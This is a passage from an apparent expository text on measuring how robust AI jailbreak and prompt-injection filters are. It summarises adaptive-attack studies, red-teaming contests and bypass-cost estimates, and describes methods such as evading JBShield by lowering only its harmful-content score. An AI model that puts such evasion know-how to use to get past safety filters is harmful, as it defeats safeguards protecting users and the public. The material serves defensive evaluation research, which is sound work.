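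*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to AI systems. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how changing the input will affect the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, either with their scores or probabilities or without them. A chatbot's customers normally see the output alone, but anyone who downloads an open filter has white-box access to it.

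Testers usually assume that attackers know the filter's design. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Too many people know a design for it to stay secret, and replacing it is slow, whereas an army can change a key at once. A filter's design is hard to keep secret too, because developers publish papers and code, staff change jobs, and attackers learn from test messages. A filter also has nothing that works like a key, because an attacker can get past it even when its weights are secret.

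In Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON, a defence against prompt injection, hiding the design from the attacker helped, but the attack still succeeded in most scenarios. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably come from instructions planted in the text it read. An automated attack that had no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios with one model, and an attack with full knowledge of the design succeeded in 95%.

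### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two, including MELON, depend on a secret. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

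All four kinds of attack repeat the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to choose which words to replace. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and training rewards it for those that score well. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. People produced the fourth kind of attack in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they expected to work against each defence, and their success rates were above 90% against most of the twelve defences.

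They tested the four filters on scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated agent environment that Liu also used. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, first for a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo and then for the search attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
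|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. But PromptGuard and Model Armor had hardly stopped the fixed attack either, so their failure is not mainly due to adaptation. Adaptation better explains the result for PIGuard, where the success rate rose from 0% to 71%, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many tasks as an agent without a filter. PIGuard's resistance may come largely from a strict threshold, because it caught very few of AgentDojo's attacks when Liu limited its false alarms. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the filters would keep what resistance they had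 at an acceptable false alarm rate.

The search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which many real attackers would not see. The contest participants had less information. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but Nasr and colleagues did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters.

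People and the search attack faced the same 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. That comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

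In the contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest offered a prize for the shortest working attack, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success added to the count. Success per submission is therefore a poor measure of protection in a contest with such a prize.

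Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful. They are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

### From one successful attack to "not robust"

Nasr and colleagues mainly argue that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack of this kind beats it. They take their definition from computer security, where a defence is robust if it withstands the strongest attacker it has to face. This definition makes sense because attackers choose their methods, and a defender gains little from stopping methods they would not choose. "Not robust" therefore describes the worst case. A filter can fail this standard and still stop most of the attacks it receives, which is enough for ordinary spam.

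The argument also requires that real attackers could do what the testers did. This is plausible for open filters, since an attacker can run their own copy and read its scores. For a filter that runs on a provider's servers, the search attack alone would not show that real attackers could do the same, and the contest is better evidence.

Evaluators must also define what counts as beating a defence. An attack that succeeds 71% of the time clearly does, but a 3% success rate might be tolerable for an agent that books meeting rooms and unacceptable for one that makes payments. The claim covers any successful attack, so it doesn't distinguish between these two cases. It is strongest against a defence whose developers say that almost nothing gets through.

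These results do not show that all defences fail. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios, though such agents can do fewer kinds of task. Three of the four filters tested were small classifiers. Anthropic's two-stage filter held up far better, although it was tested against jailbreaks and under different conditions.

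Developers of a beaten defence can object that their customers need to know how likely an attack is to succeed, and that testing with an attacker who has unlimited resources shows only that one can. Many attackers make little effort, like the spammers in Hayes's collection who did not disguise the word "Viagra". Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how hard it was.

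The attacks needed far less than unlimited resources. In the successful searches against the four filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 21 and 46. The skill of the average attacker also matters less than it seems, because once one person finds a bypass, others can copy it. However, the attacker in these tests got detailed feedback and faced no risk of a ban. The tests are good evidence that bypasses exist and can be found in few queries under favourable conditions, but they do not show how likely a particular attacker is to succeed against a filter in use.

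Defences are also hard to compare when attackers have no limits. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that earlier research on image classifiers restricted attackers, for example to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Real attackers don't follow such rules, but the restriction let researchers measure progress. Attacks on language models can usually consist of any text. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real threat or a scientific problem, and that they choose narrow, well-defined problems if their aim is scientific.

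### Attacks built for a particular model

Government and industry testers have found the same gap between old and new attacks in models without a separate filter. In an early example, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Because the test tasks were not used in development, the increase cannot come from fitting the attack to individual tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

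CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. With an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, even a model that resisted 99.98% of independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of failing at least once, so a single hijacking is weak evidence that a model is poorly protected. The differences between models are more informative, and CAISI reports that they were large. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Testers who rely on attacks collected against a weak model will therefore tend to overestimate how well a strong one resists attack.

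*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. The team first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had tuned against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Because the attacks were tuned against the older model, this drop doesn't show how well Gemini 2.5 resists an attacker who adapts to it.

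They then tuned new attacks to make Gemini 2.5 leak a user's passport number, and measured the share of held-out conversations in which the single best attack text worked. The most successful method reached 53.6% in an email scenario, compared with 99.8% against Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% in a calendar scenario, compared with 100%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the model improved so much more on email. The success rate of another method, which adds random-looking text, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. In that scenario, the training stopped one method but barely weakened the other, a difference that the average success rate of 18% for old attacks did not reveal.

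### What a failed attack proves

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. As a result, nobody can disprove a claim that some protective measure is necessary, since that would require showing that a system without it is secure.

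An attack can also fail because the testers' search went badly. Shi and colleagues tested four filters on Gemini 2.0, first with attacks tuned on the unprotected model and then with attacks tuned against each filter. The table gives the success rate of the best attack text of each kind in the calendar scenario.

| Filter | What it checks | Tuned without the filter | Tuned against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
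| Perplexity filter | How improbable the wording of the retrieved text is | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The retrieved text and the response, using the same model | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | The retrieved text and the response, using another model | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | The user's request and the response, using another model | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Knowing about a filter can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can still use the older attack. Yet the adaptive attacks did worse than the older ones against two of the filters. Shi and colleagues suspect that the search got stuck because the filter gave it confusing feedback. They tested eight defences with three methods each, and the adaptive attack did worse in eight of the 24 combinations. If they had run only adaptive attacks, the retrieved data classifier would have looked fairly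 strong, with an attack success rate of 14.8%, although an existing attack beat it 68.2% of the time. They therefore recommend testing with both kinds of attack, and the higher success rate is the one to rely on.

The user instruction classifier held up against both. It sees only the user's request and the action the model is about to take, not the text the attacker planted. It is probably strong because the attacker cannot address it directly and must find a harmful action that looks like a reasonable response to the user's request. However, the attacks in this test needed only one extra tool call, and Shi and colleagues warn that their classifiers may do worse against attacks with several steps.

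Even an adaptive test by a defence's own developers can give false reassurance. JBShield, a jailbreak detector, reads a language model's internal activations and calculates one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its developers reported that no attacks succeeded, even those adapted to the detector. Derya and Sunar (2026) retested it in *Revisiting JBShield*, with full access to the model and the detector. Their first attack only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse, and succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. Trying to lower both scores equally raised this to about 14%. They then suppressed refusals and lowered only the harmful-content score, which was enough to avoid detection because JBShield needs both scores to be high. This attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time.

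Derya and Sunar calculated that rate over the 88 of 100 prompts for which their program produced an attack, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the original 100. The rate fell to 30.7% when they included the JBShield component that pushes the model towards refusing. A customer of a closed chatbot could not run this attack directly, because it requires the model's weights. But if Derya and Sunar had stopped after their first attempt, their results would have appeared to confirm that JBShield was strong.

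Derya and Sunar also built a replacement that checks the activations at three layers of the model and flags prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless prompts nor ordinary harmful ones. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. The 7% rate is encouraging, but it is not an upper limit on how often attacks could succeed. The new detector missed 42% of 50 prompts from PAIR, an older method in which a language model rewrites a request until it works, though some of the missed prompts might not have drawn a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and the attacks on it, as JBShield's developers had.

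How reassuring a failed attack is depends on how often that attack succeeds against breakable defences. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a defence is breakable, and tries an attack that beats 69% of breakable defences. Nasr and colleagues' search had that success rate in the 29 cases that people had broken. If the attack fails, the chance that the defence is breakable drops to (0.5 × 0.31)/(0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5), or about 24%. Nasr and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded in none of the scenarios that people broke, so if the tester's attack had that success rate instead, its failure would leave the chance at 50%.

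### How automated graders miscount success

Testers who run thousands of attacks cannot read every answer, so they often have a language model judge whether an attack succeeded. They may not need one for prompt injection. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the right tool with the user's private data, which a simple program can check. Jailbreaks are harder to grade because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge have trouble telling whether dangerous instructions would work.

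Automated judges can go wrong in three ways. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, which makes the defence look worse than it is. An attack may also fool the judge as well as the model, so that a successful attack is counted as a failure. The third problem arises when the defence uses a filter that resembles the judge. In the extreme case, the filter uses the same model as the judge and blocks everything the judge classifies as harmful, so the measured success rate is zero even if harmful answers get through.

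Grading errors distort the results of strong defences the most. If an attack's true success rate is s, and the judge recognises a share c of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the measured rate is sc + (1 − s)f. If c is 90% and f is 2%, a true rate of 50% is measured as 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 1% is measured as 2.9%, and about two thirds of the apparent successes are actually failures.

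Adaptive attacks make the judge's errors a bigger problem, because they search for whatever the judge scores highly. If a judge wrongly accepts only one failure in 1,000, an attack that makes 800 independent failed attempts still has a 55% chance of at least one false success. An attack that learns from the judge's scores can find a false success far more efficiently. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers was supposed to make a model produce a certain phrase, but it raised its score by repeating the phrase many times in the input, which did not show whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand. Checking only the apparent successes is usually manageable, but it misses real successes that the judge marked as failures, so testers also need to read a random sample of the attempts marked as failures.

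## How much effort a bypass takes

Skilled testers eventually find a way past nearly every filter, so it is more useful to measure how the chance of a bypass grows with effort than to ask whether one is possible. Let F(e) be the share of attackers who have found a bypass after each has spent effort e. F never falls as e grows, but the curves of two filters can cross. One filter may stop almost every attacker for ten hours and then fail against those who continue, while another lets a few through at once and stops the rest. Which is better depends on how long attackers are likely to keep trying.

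### Counting queries to a spam filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) included effort in their definition of how hard a filter is to bypass. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek objected that a real spammer has to learn about the filter by sending test messages. In their model, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The spammer can then send the filter any message and see whether it passes, and each test counts as one query.

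Let c(x) be 1 if the filter blocks message x and 0 if it accepts it. Let a(x) be what the spammer loses by sending x instead of the ideal advertisement. In the simplest version, this is the number of words changed. The minimal adversarial cost is then

MAC = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0,

which is the loss on the cheapest message that passes. Getting some message through is trivial, since the spammer already has an acceptable one that sells nothing. The difficulty is in finding a cheap one. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if some method always finds a message that costs only MAC, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the description of the filter and the two starting messages. In a looser version, the method only has to find an accepted message with a(x) ≤ k × MAC. They proved that filters that add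 up word weights are learnable with k = 2 if every changed word costs the same.

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. The filters that Lowd and Meek tested had almost 290,000 features, and the square of that is about 84 billion. They therefore measured how many queries their search used against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a method equivalent to logistic regression. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list of words that the spammer could try.

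| Words the spammer could try | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
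| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

The search never found a message that needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. Using a shorter word list cut the queries at least tenfold and added only 2 to 11 words to the median message. The number of queries therefore depends on the attack method as well as the filter, and Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer who knew the field could manage with far fewer. Their filters were also unusually strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail, and spam would need fewer changes to get past a more lenient filter.

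The medians leave out the searches that failed. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the search never found a word that changed the verdict. If those runs were counted as needing more queries than any successful run, the median for maximum entropy would rise to the 69th percentile of the successful runs. Lowd and Meek leave them out because a spammer could start again with a different pair of messages, but the queries already made would still count as effort.

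### What each unit of effort hides

Queries are easy to count, and a provider can limit them. But a prompt that took a day to plan and the fiftieth rewording of an old one each count as one query. In the test of Anthropic's newest two-stage filter, people sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly one every half minute. Few people can invent a new attack that quickly, so most of the queries were probably variations on earlier ones.

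Expert hours are closer to the effort an attacker has to make. However, a specialist gets more done in an hour than a novice, and hours exclude work that other people have already done. Someone can look up and apply a published jailbreak in minutes, even if its inventor needed weeks. Calendar time matters to a defender who hopes to fix a weakness before anyone uses it, but it depends on how many people are searching. A hundred people working 30 hours each can do 3,000 hours of work in one week.

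Computing time is the easiest measure of effort to reproduce. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests. A GPU hour here means an hour on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, so the search would take about 80 years on one chip or three days on 10,000. Such a figure leaves out the work of writing the search program, and a poor program can use a great deal of computing time without finding anything.

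### How success grows with repeated tries

The formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that every request is equally hard, but real requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the harmful requests in a test have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average chance is about 5%, and if every request had that chance, over 99% would succeed within 100 tries. With the mixture, about 50% succeed within 100 tries and about 82% within 10,000. Almost all of the early successes come from the easy requests, so they are a poor guide to how many tries the hard ones take.

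Longer conversations are another form of effort. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several turns, on 15 models. The single-message tests showed little difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, with attack success rates of 2.19% and 2.74%, but over several turns the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones. An attacker who is allowed several turns can stop after the first, so allowing more effort can't by itself lower the success rate. The two tests probably differed in more than length.

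### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A test of 1,000 prompts will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, but a large provider handles far more than 100,000 prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a small sample. It builds on a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues, who found that the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once grows predictably with the number of attempts. Jones and colleagues instead forecast how dangerous the worst individual prompts will be.

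Researchers measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that draws refusals in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, the researchers found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extended it to larger n.

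Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Making the prompt ten times rarer has shrunk the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the next two tenfold steps shrink it by the same ratio, to 2.67 and then 1.78, one prompt in 10,000 will work at least 0.2% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7% of the time.

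Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the method's predictions of when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

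The method assumes that users' prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model, but they did not study this. Their forecasts are therefore better suited to showing what many users will encounter without adapting, and are closer to a minimum for a determined attacker.

Newer work tries to measure the small probabilities more accurately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) covers models that testers can only query from outside. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics that treats a rare event as a chain of less rare ones. If a tenth of the samples at each of six levels reach the next, the final event has a probability of one in a million, which testers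 can estimate without drawing millions of samples. These results could replace the cruder estimates that go into Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

### Tests that end without a bypass

Many tests of strong filters end before anyone finds a bypass. These tests still show that the first bypass takes longer than the test lasted. Statisticians call such observations "censored". Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. The same method works for filters, with the first bypass in place of death.

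Suppose five testers attack a filter. One finds a bypass after 10 hours and another after 40, while the other three give up after 20, 50 and 50 hours. The two successful times average 25 hours, but that average leaves out the 120 hours the other three spent. If bypasses occur at a constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of bypasses divided by all the hours worked, which is 2/170, or one bypass per 85 hours.

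The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the whole curve without assuming a constant rate. Each time a tester succeeds, it calculates the share of the remaining testers who did not succeed at that point, then multiplies these shares together. Here the shares are 4/5 at 10 hours and 2/3 at 40 hours, when only three testers were left. Their product is 53%, so F(40) is about 47%. The method assumes that testers who gave up would have done as well as those who continued, which is questionable if people quit because they are making no progress.

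Suppose testers work for 3,000 hours and find no bypass. At a constant rate of λ bypasses per hour, the chance of this is e^(−3000λ). That chance is 5% when λ is about 3/3000, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one bypass per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who works for 100 hours has about a 10% chance of success, and one who works for 1,000 hours has about a 63% chance. To lower the bound to one bypass per 10,000 hours, testers would need to work for about 30,000 hours without finding a bypass.

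The rate at which testers find bypasses is probably not constant. Testers learn what the filter reacts to, which raises their chances, but they also try their most promising ideas first and may then run out. A newcomer can bring a method that nobody has tried. How the hours are divided between people also matters. If a bypass takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, a hundred testers who each stop after 30 hours will work 3,000 hours without finding it, but a single attacker who keeps going for 100 hours will find it.

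### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

The widely quoted figure of 3,000 hours comes from Anthropic's first large test, which Sharma and colleagues describe. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. It counted 183 people as active because they had each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filter at least three times. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against a paid survey of the testers, and got a mean of 4,720 with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that relying on the testers' own reports may have made the estimate too high.

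None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. The filter failed on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in over 30, so the choice of questions affects how strong a filter appears.

With no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, the upper bound on the rate is about one per 1,600 hours, though uncertainty in the hours means it could be anywhere from one per 1,100 to one per 2,500. One report had seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but Anthropic traced this to a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a failure of the filter. The distinction makes no difference to an attacker, and counting the report raises the bound to about one per 1,000 hours.

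The active testers spent an average of 26 hours each, so the test is little evidence of what one person could do in several hundred hours. The filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but that study tested it only against automated attacks, so the bound does not apply to it.

The public contest of February 2025 produced a universal jailbreak. If all four people who cleared the eight questions count as successes, the contest's 3,700 hours yielded one success per 925 hours. But all four succeeded in the last two of the seven days. If the success rate were constant and effort were spread evenly across the days, the chance of that would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%.

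Cunningham and colleagues then compared four later systems by high-risk bypasses per query. A bypass counts as high-risk if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table, an exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming a constant rate.

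| System | Queries | High-risk bypasses | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The bypass rate fell with each new system, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, testers would still have had about a 15% chance of finding at most one bypass in 198,000 queries. The three newer systems together had eight bypasses in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that judging the prompt and answer together helps.

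Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the successful attacks took. The only one on the newest system took one tester 30 hours, but all the testers together, including those who failed, spent 1,736 hours. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions on the single-exchange classifier took 100 hours, far longer than the average tester spent in the first campaign.

### The UK institute's hours to a universal jailbreak

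The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for a company's complete system, including the model's own training to refuse. In early tests, before 2025, bypasses took very little effort. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers tried the same attacks five times.

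The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier system and over seven hours to get it from the later one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

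Two measurements can't support wording that strong. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, and the seven hours on inventing a new one, so the first figure leaves out the inventor's work. If each figure comes from a single search and bypasses occur at a constant rate, two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large in the later one's favour about 2% of the time. The later system was therefore probably stronger, but the true ratio of average bypass times could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600.

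The time a bypass takes also varies widely at any one time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, puts it at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Someone could therefore show an impressive trend or none by choosing which company and which kind of request to compare. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

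The 2026 results are mostly about cyberattacks, so they do not extend the biological series. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, expert hours become a less useful measure, because experts do not have to rebuild it for each new system.

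### Stronger filters or weaker testers

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, so the true costs for these two models could be slightly higher or many times higher.

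Because the conditions were the same, most of the hundredfold difference probably comes from the systems. But the absolute figures depend on who is attacking. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the UK institute had found them in every round before GPT-5.6 launched. OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, which may explain the difference. But the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, so FAR.AI's attacks may have been weaker.

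Tests of Anthropic's two-stage system without a probe give clearer evidence that results depend on who does the testing. Participants in the company's reward programme sent 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

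Anthropic also changed the rules of its tests. For the last two systems in the table, it raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and let testers practise on the old ones with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the testers, which would make the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also stopped counting queries against a credit allowance. If people then sent more variations of each idea, bypasses per query would fall even if the filter were no stronger. The company also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting some that would have counted as high-risk.

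A company can separate changes in its filter from changes in its testers' skill by keeping the old filter and having the same people attack both versions, with half of them starting on each. Suppose testers took 30 hours to break the old filter last year, and today's testers take 30 hours to break the new one but only 10 hours to break the old one. The new filter is then about three times as hard to break. Comparing only the two 30-hour results would hide that improvement, because the testers also got better.

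## What an attack costs and what it earns

The hours and queries that testers count measure the effort of finding a bypass. An attacker also has to pay for access to the model and replace any accounts that the provider bans, but can spread the cost of the search over every later use. Let D be the cost of finding a bypass and n the number of times it succeeds before it stops working. Each attempt costs a, including the attacker's time, and succeeds with probability s. With probability b it leads to a ban, and a new account costs A. The average cost of one successful use is then

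C = D/n + (a + bA)/s.

In July 2026, FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000 for the two strongest models. Suppose an attacker finds one for that amount. Each attempt then costs $0.50, and half of the attempts succeed. One attempt in 20 loses the attacker a $20 account, which adds an average of $1 per attempt. The second term is therefore (0.50 + 1)/0.5, or $3.

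| Who uses the bypass | Successful uses | Search, per use | Access and bans, per use | Total per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finder alone | 10 | $1,400 | $3 | $1,403 |
| A group that shares the cost | 10,000 | $1.40 | $3 | $4.40 |
| Someone who copies it from a public post | Any number | $0 | $3 | $3 |

Once the bypass is public, the $14,000 cost of developing it no longer protects anyone. The provider can still raise the second term, the cost of each use. If half of all attempts led to a ban, a copied bypass would cost $21 per use instead of $3. The provider can also keep n, the number of uses, small by repairing the filter quickly. If it repairs the filter after ten uses, the average cost per use stays at about $1,400, even if hundreds of people have a copy by then.

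### What 350 million spam messages earned

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a spam-sending botnet (a network of infected computers), to find out how many messages it takes to make a sale. Storm's owners passed their instructions through intermediary computers, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in the instructions so that some of the spam led to their own copy of the pharmacy site it advertised. Storm would have sent this spam anyway. The researchers counted each click on "Checkout" as a sale, but the visitor then got an error message and the site collected no payment details.

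In 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million of the altered pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages.

Hiring a botnet to send that much spam would have cost over $25,000, roughly ten times the sales. The spammer would also have kept only about half of the sales as commission, so Kanich and colleagues calculate that the price would have had to be 20 times lower for the spammer to break even. They think Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, because it went to virtually the same mix of addresses as the messages that spread Storm to new computers, which only the owners had a reason to send. From the roughly 1.5% of the botnet they saw, they estimate total pharmacy sales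 of $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active.

These figures are rough. With 28 sales, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 19 to 40, and nobody knows whether the buyers' cards would have worked. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other spam campaigns.

### How a filter can end a business

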